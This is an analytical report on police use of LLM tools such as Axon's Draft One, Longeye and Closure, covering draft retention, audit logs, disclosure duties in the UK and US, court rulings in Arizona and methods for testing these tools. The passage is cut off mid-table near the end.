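In July 2025, EFF reported that Axon's Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

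Without the software's first draft, nobody can tell whether a false sentence in a report came from the officer or the software. FAS quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The first draft would show whether the software had added that officer to the report.

Some departments couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the disclosure's wording, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When police in Frederick, Colorado, needed a list, Axon first said the product had no filter for this, then exported the data from its own internal tracking.

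In *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025), Axon replied that Draft One followed existing police practice, in which only the final, approved report is saved and open to disclosure. The company added that an unalterable audit trail had always recorded each use of the tool, and that agencies could now export usage reports for each user.

Another Axon representative had compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version they type. EFF answered that a typed draft has one author, while Axon's software writes Draft One's text before it goes to the officer. EFF has the better argument, because an officer can explain in court why they deleted their own sentence but can only guess why the software wrote one.

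Axon has since added a setting that saves the draft as it stood before the officer began editing, but none of the edited versions. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the setting, which was announced for December 2025 in response to new legislation. It is off by default and available only in the United States.

The saved draft still doesn't show where every detail came from. Before Draft One writes anything, the officer can type or dictate extra details, which Axon describes as "an informal memo for your eyes only". The software works these details into the narrative and doesn't store them, although the audit trail shows that the officer provided some. If the draft mentions a knife that nobody mentions on the recording, a reviewer can't tell from the record whether the officer added it or the model invented it.

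Drafts can also be deleted too early. Agencies can have the software delete a draft once it has deleted all the recordings behind it. A California agency that chose this option would break the state's retention rule if the official report lasted longer than the recordings, and Axon advises California agencies to leave it off. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of an incident also deletes the whole original draft, unless someone has downloaded it first.

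Comparing drafts with final reports is technically feasible. A June 2025 Axon document describes making this comparison to analyse edits, filtering personal details out of the transcript summaries involved, and storing the results (Axon, 2025). A police force could use the same kind of comparison to see which errors its officers correct.

### What a full record costs

Storage is probably the smallest cost. Suppose an entry contains 100 kilobytes of text plus a 12-byte score for each of 100,000 messages, or about 1.3 megabytes in total. A force that ran 1,000 such searches a day would need

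1.3 MB × 1,000 × 365 ≈ 475 GB a year

That is about as much as 240 hours of body-camera video at 2 GB an hour. Copying images and footage into the log would take far more space, so the log should instead record each original's location and hash.

Keeping more records also means more material to review for disclosure. The Axon manager's "headaches" are real work for police and prosecutors, particularly if a case produces dozens of nearly identical drafts. Software that highlights the differences between drafts would reduce the reading. What the defence may obtain is a separate legal question, but it cannot obtain a record that the force never stored.

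The most serious drawback of keeping a log is the loss of privacy. A log that copies retrieved passages may contain a rape victim's messages or an informant's name, and the prompts alone show whom police suspected. These copies can also remain after a court has ordered the force to delete the original. Storing message numbers instead of the text exposes less, but the numbers are useless once the data extracted from the phone has been deleted. The log and the extracted data therefore need the same deletion date, and the system should record everyone who opens the log.

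### Who should inspect the logs

A supervisor on the case can check individual entries before an arrest. An audit team outside the investigation is better suited to looking for patterns across cases, because the supervisor may share the detective's theory. The team could look for detectives whose queries name only one suspect, officers who sign summaries without opening any source, and searches unconnected to a current case. A sudden fall in the share of messages a tool flags would also deserve attention, especially just after the supplier updates the model.

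By default, Draft One blocks drafts for felonies and for incidents that involved an arrest. Its audit trail records the incident type, charge level and arrest status that the officer entered with each request, so an auditor can already find an officer who entered "felony", was blocked and then tried again with "misdemeanor".

Other measures are easy to misread. Axon lets agencies require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft, but moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can reach the target without correcting any facts. The experiment by Beck and colleagues showed that time spent is no better a measure.

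Auditors also need to compare a sample of entries with the evidence, because a log can show that an officer approved a sentence but not whether it was true. FAS reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, tried monthly audits that compared AI-generated reports with video footage. Auditors of a triage tool could similarly read some of the messages it ranked below the cut-off, starting with searches that led police to drop a suspect.

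Outside inspectors provide a check on the force. Data protection regulators in the EU and the UK can already ask to see the logs that the law requires. They and the police inspectorate would also need access to the model's working, in a format they can search without the supplier's help. Otherwise they would have to rely on the supplier, like the police in Frederick, who had to ask Axon which of their reports its software had written.

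## Disclosure to the defence and challenge in court

An audit trail may show that the message "L never turned up" ranked 46th in a search about Liam Shaw. This helps Liam only if his lawyer receives the message or learns about the search. Both depend on disclosure, the process by which the defence receives material that the prosecution does not intend to use at trial.

### What the prosecution owes the defence

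In England and Wales, the main duties come from the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its Code of Practice, which the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) summarises. Investigators must follow every reasonable line of inquiry, including any that may clear the suspect. They must also record and keep relevant material, which is anything that appears to have some bearing on the offence, the person under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not affect the case.

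A disclosure officer lists the unused material on schedules for the prosecutor. The defence normally receives the schedule of non-sensitive items but not the schedule of sensitive items. The prosecutor must then disclose any item that could reasonably be thought to weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence. This duty continues as the case develops, for example when the defence serves a statement setting out an alibi.

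The government has agreed to make clear in the Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure (2024) that this is an objective test. The guidelines cover investigators, prosecutors and defence lawyers. If "L never turned up" meets the test, it makes no difference that an officer honestly believed the software would have found it.

In the United States, the core duty comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. Prosecutors violate the Constitution if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. *Brady* does not require a list of everything else the police hold, though state and federal rules may give the defence more.

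In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must find out about evidence known to the police that is favourable to the defence. They can hardly do so without knowing which tools the police use. *Integrating AI* (2025), the Justice Speakers Institute's guide for American prosecutors, therefore advises them to assess how police in their area use generative AI.

### Evidence that nobody has read

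These duties work best when someone knows what the material contains. Liam's friend's phone holds 41,200 messages, and the model that answered the detective's question received only 20 of them. A disclosure officer might list the whole download as one item. The Code requires a separate description of anything that might meet the disclosure test, but the officer can't describe the message "L never turned up" without first finding it. Liam's lawyer would see an entry for a phone download and have no reason to ask for that message.

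An American prosecutor might argue that nobody on the prosecution side knew about the message. Liam's lawyer could answer that the police had it and that a fairer search would have found it. Giving the defence the whole download avoids this argument, but a public defender may have less time to read it than the police did. Liam also has to find the message before he can argue that it would have changed the result.

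A search can find useful evidence and still leave the defence unaware of another lead. Suppose the software sends a detective to a lockup, who finds stolen jewellery there. The prosecution can prove its case at trial with the jewellery, photographs and the detective's account of finding it, without mentioning the search. The defence may then never learn that the same search ranked messages about Craig too low for anyone to read.

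Omissions are less likely to be discovered when a suspect pleads guilty. The Home Office supports letting officers in some serious cases skip the full schedule of unused material before charge if the suspect is likely to plead guilty, and complete it if the suspect later pleads not guilty. This avoids unnecessary work, but a suspect may plead guilty because of a one-sided summary before anyone has listed the other material. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors need not disclose evidence that merely undermines a witness's credibility before a plea. Lower courts disagree about whether the same applies to evidence of innocence.

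### Are prompts, drafts and rankings unused material?

Records of an AI search may themselves be relevant material. Calder and colleagues found no consensus on whether police must record, store and list a tool's drafts and metadata, and they think prompt conversations raise the same problem. But they think it is clear that if a model invents evidence in a witness statement and an officer removes it, the faulty version should still appear on the schedule as a draft.

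When Hertfordshire Constabulary trialled ADA, the tool that drafted witness statements, the evaluators reported a "need to disclose all versions of the transcript and statement" that officers produced with it. This added work for the disclosure officer and the CPS. The finding comes from one force's trial of one tool, and no court has made it a general rule.

The Code's broad definition of relevant material gives a reasonable starting point. Applied to the burglary case, it might work like this:

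| Record | Why it could matter | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Draft statement with an invented detail | It differs from the account the witness signed | List it separately and explain the error |
| Prompt asking for messages showing Liam's guilt | It suggests that police looked for evidence in one direction | List it with the record of the search |
| Ranking that puts "L never turned up" 46th | It shows why the detective missed the message | List the ranking and disclose the message |
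| Ten drafts that differ only in punctuation | They probably have no effect on the case | Group them in one entry |

The prosecutor must decide whether a listed record meets the disclosure test, so the defence does not receive it automatically. A description such as "AI search log" would be too vague for this decision because it doesn't show that the prompt concerned only Liam. Police might also place the record on the sensitive schedule to protect their methods, and the defence would then not see the entry. If the record met the disclosure test, the prosecution would need a judge's permission to withhold it in the public interest.

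Disclosing drafts can harm an honest witness. If a tool adds a knife to a victim's account and the victim deletes it, a defence lawyer could present the deletion as a change of story. Calder and colleagues also warn that many rounds of drafting may suggest that police influenced the witness, and that an LLM may make two officers' statements so similar that they appear to have colluded. The original recording is the best answer to these suspicions because it shows what the witness said before the software changed anything.

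The defence has a harder task if the police never saved the AI-generated draft. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), a defendant in the United States must normally show that police acted in bad faith when they failed to preserve potentially useful evidence. If the product deleted drafts by default, the officer could say that nobody chose to destroy this one.

An alleged case in Derbyshire shows how much work can follow when AI use is discovered late. A detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork intended to influence charging decisions. Thorne reports that several rape convictions are under review. Murphy-Johns (2026) reports in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that the CPS has been contacting defence teams and courts that the conduct may have affected. A searchable record of AI use would at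 least make affected cases easier to identify.

### Using AI for the disclosure review itself

Police can also use AI to decide what to disclose. The barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended this in a review published in March 2025. In July 2026 the government accepted 35 of his 45 recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026).

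The most important change for triage would amend the Code so that officers and prosecutors could use technology to identify relevant material, find items that may meet the disclosure test and review large volumes of those items. It would also make clear that nobody has to read every item manually in every case. Peters & Peters, a law firm, notes that the Code had not addressed whether technology could replace line-by-line review. The firm welcomes the reforms but says the framework gives little detail.

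The case for change extends beyond huge fraud investigations. The Home Office cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases in which the CPS later took no further action. Faster review could also help defendants by getting useful material to them earlier. The government describes the technology as an aid to professional judgement that does not replace anyone's legal duties.

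Even a good tool can fail at this task. Suppose a phone contains ten messages that would help the defence, and the tool has a 90% chance of finding each one. If its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

A defendant may need the one message that the AI search missed, and running the same search again during disclosure would probably miss it again. If that search and a second, independent method each found 90% of relevant messages, only 1% would escape both, and the chance of finding all of ten relevant messages would rise to about 90% (0.99^10). Real methods miss some of the same messages, so the gain would be smaller. The disclosure officer should still do more than reuse the detective's search. Once the defendant has served a defence statement, the officer could build new searches around it.

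Some existing protection does not depend on a ranking. Under presumptions in the Attorney General's guidelines, police should normally list certain categories of material because they often meet the disclosure test. A further review by the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson recommended abolishing these presumptions, which create a lot of redaction work. The government is testing a simpler approach but declined to remove the presumptions entirely, because officers might then overlook material that the defence should receive.

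For the schedules, Leveson recommended that AI write summaries of the listed items, and the government plans to introduce this gradually after pilots. It will also allow "metadata schedules", which list details such as file names, dates and senders. These can give the defence a quick overview of a large collection, but if an entry shows only that a friend sent a message at 11:40pm, the defence can't tell that the message supports Liam's alibi.

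The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, has used software to review documents since before LLMs were common. In its Rolls-Royce investigation, which ended in a settlement in 2017, it used machine learning to help identify documents protected by legal privilege, a narrower task than deciding what might help a defendant. The SFO also routinely writes a Disclosure Management Document, which explains to the defence and the court how it is handling the material. CPS guidance requires one in Crown Court cases.

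Fisher wanted these documents to name the technology used and the steps taken to check its quality, and he wanted an officer to certify that the tool was set up correctly and operated competently. The government accepted the extra information in principle but preferred organisation-wide assurance to personal certification. It is fair not to make a detective vouch for a model's inner workings, but Liam's lawyer wouldn't learn from a general assurance that this search used a one-sided prompt and stopped at 20 messages. The documents should give the prompt and the stopping point for each case.

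Most of this was still a plan in July 2026, although the police and CPS had already worked on a joint procedure for AI in investigations. The government had promised to update the Code, write a cross-agency protocol on AI and set up a forum that includes defence lawyers and judges. That government has since left office, so a force should not treat its promises as changes already in the Code.

### Challenging AI output at trial

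Defence lawyers in England and Wales can ask a court to exclude prosecution evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence, and may exclude it if using it would make the proceedings too unfair. The defence could plausibly challenge a witness statement that a model has altered. The argument is much weaker for physical evidence, such as jewellery found in a lockup, because the jewellery is the same whether a model or a neighbour led police to it. In a magistrates' court, the people who exclude a statement have usually read it already, and Calder and colleagues warn that it may still influence them.

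A defence lawyer may also face the presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, the prosecution had to prove that a computer was operating properly before relying on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the common-law presumption applied instead. The presumption drew heavy criticism after the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using unreliable data from its Horizon accounting system. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice put the rule under review by opening a call for evidence on software-generated evidence, but this did not itself change the law.

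The presumption that a computer was working properly fits LLMs badly, because a model can invent a detail without any malfunction. A court should therefore ask how often the tool makes this kind of error and whether anyone checked the claim in question. Even repealing the presumption entirely would do little to help the defence challenge leads the tool produced, because the prosecution seldom offers a search ranking as evidence.

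In August 2025 an American judicial rules committee proposed a more direct test for federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, and published it for public comment. The rule would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness would have to be an expert to give the same evidence. The party offering the evidence would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. On the normal timetable for federal rules, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

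Rule 707 might apply if a prosecutor used an LLM's analysis of 100,000 messages to prove how a drug network operated. If the LLM had only found one of those messages and the prosecutor offered the message itself, the rule would not apply, and the court would consider the message's authenticity and relevance rather than how it was found.

Any serious challenge to the output also needs someone who can explain it. Calder and colleagues write that it is unclear who would qualify as an expert on such a tool, or how much a court would need to know about its inner workings. People with the right skills may be unavailable or may struggle to explain the tool to non-specialists. The supplier may have closed or may ignore requests, and the version that police used may no longer exist. A supplier's engineer would know the product but have an interest in defending it, while an independent specialist might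 know LLMs in general but have no access to the one police used.

A defence lawyer can make some challenges without an expert. If a summary places Liam in a white van and the cited messages don't, the lawyer only needs to show the court both texts. An expert matters more when the dispute is about a missing item, a slanted ranking or the tool's error rate.

### Two rulings in Arizona

In autumn 2026 a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to decide how much weight to give police paperwork written with AI. The first case began on 29 October, when a state trooper arrested a man on suspicion of drunk driving. The trooper alleged in the report that the man had driven at 100 mph, smelled of alcohol and shown all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

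*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes a police report that ended with a notice that Truleo AI had helped to generate it. The notice also said that all the facts came solely from the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, who heard the case, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations. He therefore could not determine probable cause "at this time" and released the suspect.

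The case continued after the ruling, and the man missed a court date on 12 November. The police department's lawyer told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against camera footage and other evidence before a supervisor reviews it. Even if that policy is sound, the commissioner could not tell from it which sentences the software had written or whether this trooper had followed the rules.

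In the second case, police in Gilbert, a town near Phoenix, arrested a woman on 12 November after a domestic disturbance. The officer's notice stated that Draft One had generated the report and that the officer had reviewed and edited it. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) presents this as another case in which AI use led Fenzel to find no probable cause, but the details support a narrower reading.

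Fenzel rejected the felony charge of aggravated assault because there was too little information about whether the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury. The report recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the victim, which would be a problem even in a report written entirely by hand. He found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the notice revealed so little about how much the AI had contributed.

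Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the television station ABC15 had obtained an email on the subject from the county prosecutor's office to police agencies. The email is dated 10 November, before the second arrest. In it, the office's police liaison admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know what judges expected, but offered a model notice. Officers would state that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, that all the facts came from their own investigation, and that AI had not determined probable cause.

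This wording suits an officer who asked a chatbot to tidy a finished report. It would be misleading for Draft One, which writes the first version of the narrative. A standard notice also doesn't help answer Fenzel's question, because its wording is the same for every report. A more useful notice would state what the software received, whether it or the officer wrote the first draft, and which allegations the officer checked against the recording. The court could then ask for the draft if a disputed sentence mattered.

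### What the rulings mean for search tools

These were early decisions by one commissioner and do not bind other courts. They also concerned the authorship of a document the court was reading. A detective who uses an LLM to find a message and then writes the arrest report without its help might have no reason to add a notice, even though the software had a greater influence on the investigation.

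Fenzel's reasoning could still apply if the detective repeats something the software inferred. For example, the report might state that "Liam Shaw arranged to meet at a lockup" when the message names only "L" and the software supplied the name. A court can't weigh that statement properly without knowing this. If the report instead quotes the message and explains why the detective thinks L is Liam, the court can judge the inference for itself, and the search matters less.

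The rulings offer little help with omissions. Probable cause depends mainly on whether the facts before the court are enough to justify the charge, and the message "L never turned up" was not among them. American defendants can challenge a warrant if an officer deliberately or recklessly left out important facts. An officer who never saw the message did not leave it out deliberately, so the defence would have to argue that relying on 20 of 41,200 messages was reckless. The Arizona cases did not raise that question.

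### Should the defence have the same tools?

Liam knows things the police don't, such as his friends' nicknames and where he was that night, so his lawyer could think of better searches than a disclosure officer would. With access to the tool, the lawyer could also test whether a neutral prompt ranks "L never turned up" higher. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom* reports that some defence lawyers have already used AI on disclosed material in criminal trials to identify key evidence and people of interest. But such tools can search only what the prosecution has handed over.

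Fisher proposed an Intensive Disclosure Regime for the most complex Crown Court cases. The prosecution would tell the court how it had set up its technology, and the defence would say whether it agreed with the search methods. A hearing would then settle what the defence should be told about the tools, and possibly whether it should have access to the tools themselves. The government agreed only to explore a pilot, drawing on similar measures at Southwark Crown Court. An ordinary burglary case involving one phone would probably not qualify, even if the outcome depended on an AI search.

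Privacy is the strongest objection to opening the whole collection. Liam's friend's phone may contain medical details, intimate photographs and messages from people unconnected to the burglary. In a rape case, the phone may belong to the complainant. The government rejected a related proposal to return large amounts of seized material to defendants without a schedule. It argued that full copies could conflict with the duty to extract only what an inquiry needs, add to forensic backlogs and require extensive redaction.

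Another obstacle is the cost of licences, secure computers and the hours that lawyers spend searching. Legal aid in England and Wales has covered some work before charge since 2021, but the government acknowledges that few lawyers claim it. Confidentiality is also a problem, because the audit trail that protects Liam from a one-sided police search would record his own lawyer's questions, which could reveal the defence strategy. The defence would need a separate log that police and prosecutors couldn't open.

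With identical software, the defence would also miss the same material as the police, such as voice notes that the tool failed to transcribe. A different product might find them. *The Quality Assessment of LLM in Digital Forensics*, by Costantini, Galvan and colleagues, proposes comparing the tools of the prosecution, defence and civil party on an invented fraud case with known answers. They have published a method and a dataset but no comparison of tools. Their proposed measure of misses needs care, since it appears to divide missed messages by all messages of that type. On a phone with 100,000 messages, of which 500 are relevant, a tool that missed 50 relevant messages would have a miss rate of 0.05% by that measure, although it had missed 10% of the relevant ones.

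Leveson suggested a less intrusive arrangement in which the defence proposes search terms, subject to a judge's decision, and the prosecution runs them and discloses the results. The government accepted the principle but said the idea needed further work on cost, delay and how it would apply to AI tools. Search terms are easy to define for a keyword search, but with an LLM the parties would also have to agree on the full prompt, the number of passages the model receives and what happens to messages it refuses to process.

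This is probably the best starting point for an ordinary case. Liam's lawyer could submit five questions, and an officer could run them on the full download, remove unrelated private material and disclose the relevant results. The officer should also report how many messages each search returned and how many the software could not read. If the searches returned suspiciously little, the lawyer could ask the judge to order a different search or a random sample of the unread messages, without receiving the full download.

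## Testing the tools and measuring their results

A defence lawyer may be able to test a search tool on one phone, but a police force deciding whether to buy it needs to know how it performs across many cases. Published accounts of deployments rarely include that information. They seldom count errors, and they mix figures for material processed, staff time saved, leads found and cases solved. The amount of material processed doesn't show whether a tool helped, because software can process a thousand hours of calls overnight without finding anything useful.

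### Longeye and Closure in American departments

The most specific claim about time savings comes from Oklahoma City. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, a detective there used to spend about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' jail calls and now spends less than five using Longeye. This is her own estimate, and it doesn't include a count of what each method found. Some of the time saved may come from calls that nobody listens to any more, which is a real saving only if those calls contained nothing important.

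A colleague used Longeye to translate ten of a suspect's calls and found a confession in a child rape case. Anyone can check the confession against the recording. But the case was already heading for trial, so the confession made a plea agreement likely rather than solving the crime, and an interpreter could have translated the ten calls.

Longeye's founder, Guillaume Delépine, said the software had processed 25 million files for 35 agencies in a few months of 2026, or about 34 years of detective work. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is less than nine seconds per file. The 34 years is probably an estimate of how long people would have needed, since detectives would never have opened most of these files. Courts have not yet decided most of the cases in which police used the software.

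In Redmond, Washington, Longeye searched 60 hours of jail calls in minutes and helped confirm key evidence in a cold case, according to GeekWire's *From AI to drones, Redmond police chief builds a high-tech department* (2025). A Longeye press release quotes the police chief, Darrell Lowe, as saying the tool cut months off investigations and found leads his detectives might have missed. Lowe also runs a public safety technology consultancy, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence than his account.

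Government Technology's *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?* reports Delépine's account of two cases in San Mateo County, California. In a homicide investigation, Longeye searched 537 jail calls and flagged one exchange that sounded like a confession. In a robbery investigation, it searched about 300,000 cell tower records and found seven phones that had been near both robberies. Four belonged to telemarketing companies, and the other three communicated only with one another. Ordinary database software can also find phones that appear in two lists, so the robbery case is weak evidence for using an LLM.

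In one call described in the same article, a priest read a suspect a Bible passage in Spanish about confessing sins, and Longeye wrongly flagged it as a confession. Investigators listened to 15 seconds of the call and moved on. Amy Kimpel, a law professor who directs an innocence clinic, wondered how many investigators would do the same if the mistake were less obvious. Nobody has published how many of Longeye's flags were wrong or how many real confessions it missed.

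Closure has the best-documented link between a search and a conviction. In *Can AI Solve Cold Cases?*, Anderson (2026) describes an investigator in Del Norte County, California, who loaded 30 jail calls into Closure and had the passcode to the suspect's iPhone within minutes. Evidence from the phone led a jury to convict the suspect of sexual assault and other crimes. The investigator doubted he would ever have found the code himself, but if the calls averaged 15 minutes, one person could have listened to all of them in seven and a half hours. His argument is stronger in another case, where the suspect made over 700 calls, because listening to those would take more than a month.

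Another of Anderson's examples is much weaker. Prosecutors in Placer County used Closure in the case of Daniel Serafini, a former baseball player convicted of murder. His trial took place in the summer of 2025, but Closure didn't begin contracting with agencies, including the Placer County prosecutors, until late that year. If those dates are right, prosecutors used it for the hearings after the trial, so it can't have influenced the verdict.

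Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tested Closure for four months, mainly on jail calls, before the city approved a five-year contract for $375,000, according to KTOO's *Anchorage police adopt AI to analyze investigative data*. The police chief told Axios that a detective new to a case could get up to speed in hours instead of weeks. Neither account includes a measured comparison. The department had already shown it could test a supplier's promise when it rejected Draft One for not saving significant time, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024).

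### British cases and a missing child in New Jersey

The British government makes similar claims. According to *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, an AI tool reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, "producing an early guilty plea". Watching the footage would take one officer about five months. But the announcement doesn't name the force, describe what the footage showed or give evidence that the review led to the plea.

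It also credits AI translation of "half a million e-books of data" with the arrest of an organised crime gang. This is probably the British case that involved 1.4 terabytes of phone data, which would make each e-book 2.8 megabytes, a realistic size. The gang appears to be nine men who stole £700,000 from cash machines at 51 locations in 2024. The police account of that investigation, on the regional organised crime units' website (ROCU), doesn't mention AI. It credits officers with tracking the men's movements and linking more than 3,000 withdrawals.

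Police made the first arrests in December 2024, some of them at Luton Airport as suspects tried to leave the country. If the data came from phones that officers seized that day, translating it can't have led to those arrests. The translation may have helped with further arrests in Romania in July 2025. All nine men pleaded guilty, so no trial examined how much it contributed.

Avon and Somerset Police tried Söze, an Australian tool, in 2024. Sky News reported that the tool had reviewed the evidence in 27 complex cases in about 30 hours, work that would have taken a person up to 81 years, or up to three years per case. This is an estimate of speed, and the force did not publish an accuracy rate with it. It is also poor evidence about the tools available in 2026.

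In New Jersey, the Middle Township Police Department (2023) announced that it would use an AI service called Vollee to look for patterns in the case of Mark Himebaugh, an 11-year-old who disappeared in 1991. Investigation Discovery's *New Jersey Investigators Use Artificial Intelligence To Investigate 1991 Missing Child Case* reported that the police chief hoped the pilot would become a model for other cold cases. WOND's *Looking For Clues In A 35 Year Missing Child Case* (2026) reported that police were still appealing for information in November 2026, on the 35th anniversary of the disappearance. It is unclear whether Vollee used an LLM or produced any useful leads. The lack of an arrest doesn't prove that Vollee failed, because the files may not contain the evidence needed to solve the case.

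Across all these deployments, every measure lacks the figure that would make it informative:

| Measure | Example | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Material processed | 800 hours of footage in three hours | How much of it officers would have watched |
| Staff time saved | 20 hours a week cut to under five | What the detective found with each method |
| Leads found | A passcode in 30 jail calls | How many leads the tool missed |
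| Cases solved | A conviction in Del Norte County | How many similar cases police solve without the tool |
| Errors | A Bible passage flagged as a confession | How many flags officers checked, and how many were wrong |

### Why a solved case doesn't show that the tool solved it

A department that buys a tool for cold cases usually makes other changes at the same time. It chooses which cases to reopen, assigns new detectives to them and scans the old files. Any of these changes could lead to an arrest. If a department reopens 100 cold cases with the tool and solves ten, but new detectives would have solved eight of those ten without it, the tool added only two solved cases.

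Nobody can identify those two from the ten success stories, because in all of them the software found something and an arrest followed. The department would need a similar group of cases that it reopened without the tool for comparison. Suppliers also choose which stories to publicise, and they are unlikely to choose El Cajon's. Police in that California city had used Longeye on only one case by the end of the trial period, because of competing priorities rather than any fault in the product.

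A solved case can still show that a tool can do a particular task. The Del Norte passcode shows that Closure can find a short string of digits in hours of conversation. That result is a good reason to test the tool properly, but a police force can't use it to predict how often the tool will succeed.

### What a sound test needs

In May 2026, Ogbonna and colleagues published a policy brief with 20 recommendations on evaluating LLMs for policing. They advise forces to define success before they deploy a tool. Otherwise, a force that bought software to solve more burglaries may end up counting faster reading as success. They also want tests to use real police material wherever the law allows, because invented data are often too clean. For interviews, that means including regional accents, whispering, shouting and people talking over each other.

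Testing a tool on real case material requires knowing which items it should find. A closed case file identifies only some of them, because it records what detectives found. If the tool finds an important message they missed, the test could wrongly count it as an error. Experienced reviewers therefore have to read the whole collection and list the important items before the test. Testers should also avoid famous cases, because a model may have learned the outcome from news reports during training.

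Ogbonna and colleagues recommend comparing the tools' results with human performance. For a fair comparison, experienced officers need their usual keyword search and other software, because that is what they would use without the new tool. Their results also show how hard the task is. A tool that finds 70% of the important messages looks poor if officers find 90%, but impressive if they find 40%.

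Weighting errors by harm, as they also advise, requires the force to choose the weights. For example, it might count a misspelled street as one point and an invented threat as 20:

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total errors | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 30 | 2 | 32 | 30 + (2 × 20) = 70 |
| Tool B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Tool B has the better score even though it makes more errors than Tool A. The weight of 20 is a matter of judgement, and a weight of five would give Tool A the better score. The force should set the weights before the test and publish the raw counts, so that prosecutors and defence lawyers can apply their own weights.

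Testers need to report results separately for each language and dialect because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, if 50 of 1,000 relevant messages are in one dialect, and the tool finds only half of those but 92% of the other 950, its overall recall is still about 90%. The test also needs enough messages in each dialect, since a result based on five would mean very little.

Difficult test cases should include a phone shared by two people, a group with its own code words and a suspect whose best evidence is a single message. A phone with nothing relevant on it would also be useful, because a tool that returns a confident list of leads from it is likely to waste officers' time or do worse harm in real cases.

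The brief calls for continuous evaluation after deployment, and an obvious time to repeat the test is when the model changes. An update can improve the average result but miss evidence that the old version found. If the old model found 90 of 100 key messages and the new one finds 92, the new one may have found eight more but missed six that the old one caught. The force should examine those six, run the test several times because the output varies, and add cases the supplier has never seen.

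### What time savings can and can't show

Ogbonna and colleagues warn that faster work may mean officers are accepting output without checking it, and add that a lack of time savings may mean they are thinking carefully. Both are possible, but a supporter of the tool could present either result as good news, so time taken is almost useless as evidence of quality. Planting errors in the output is a better way to test whether officers are checking it.

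Time still matters in deciding whether a tool is worth its price, as long as the evaluator counts all of it, including the time spent loading evidence, checking results and correcting mistakes. Estimates aren't enough. South Yorkshire Police's prototype could halve the time spent on case files, according to one forecast, but the Police STAR Fund's project summary reports no timed comparison. The developers are now working with another force to try the prototype in a different records system, and that trial would be a good opportunity to time the work with and without the tool.

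### Starting with less sensitive crimes

Ogbonna and colleagues recommend starting live tests with less sensitive crimes such as shoplifting and moving on to sexual offences only later. A mistake about a stolen jacket usually does less damage, and a distressed victim may be unable to give meaningful consent to the use of AI on a recorded call. A victim may also withdraw consent after the software has processed the call. The brief suggests that police may need a different legal basis, agreed with their lawyers, while still telling people clearly that AI is involved.

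But shoplifting cases are also simpler. The evidence may be a few minutes of shop footage and one statement, so a good result doesn't show that a tool can search 100,000 messages between a rape complainant and a suspect. Forces can partly solve this by testing tools on closed cases of serious crime, where a missed message no longer affects the investigation, while starting live use with minor crimes. Even closed cases contain private material, so access should be tightly limited.

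### A trial with closed cases

One such trial could use 40 closed cases. Each would include a phone with about 20,000 messages, along with the other evidence police held early in the investigation. The organisers would remove anything that reveals the outcome. Two reviewers would independently read every message, then agree on a list of key items, including those that help the suspect.

Two pairs of detectives who had never worked on the case would then search it separately, one pair with the triage tool and the other with the force's usual software. Each pair would have four hours, too little time to read even half of the messages. The organisers would assign cases at random, and every pair would use the tool on half of its cases. Otherwise, the tool could look effective just because better detectives happened to use it.

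At the end, each pair would list its leads, write a handover note and say whom it would investigate next. Assessors who didn't know which pairs had used the tool would score the results.

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Key items found | Items against the suspect and items in the suspect's favour, separately |
| False leads | Proposed arrests, searches and inquiries that the evidence doesn't justify |
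| Lost leads | Lines of inquiry and suspects that the pair wrongly dropped |
| Conclusion | Right person, wrong person or not enough evidence |
| Errors in the handover note | Number and severity |
| Staff time | Preparation, searching and checking |

Counting the two kinds of key item separately could change the verdict on a tool. These results are invented:

| Key items | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
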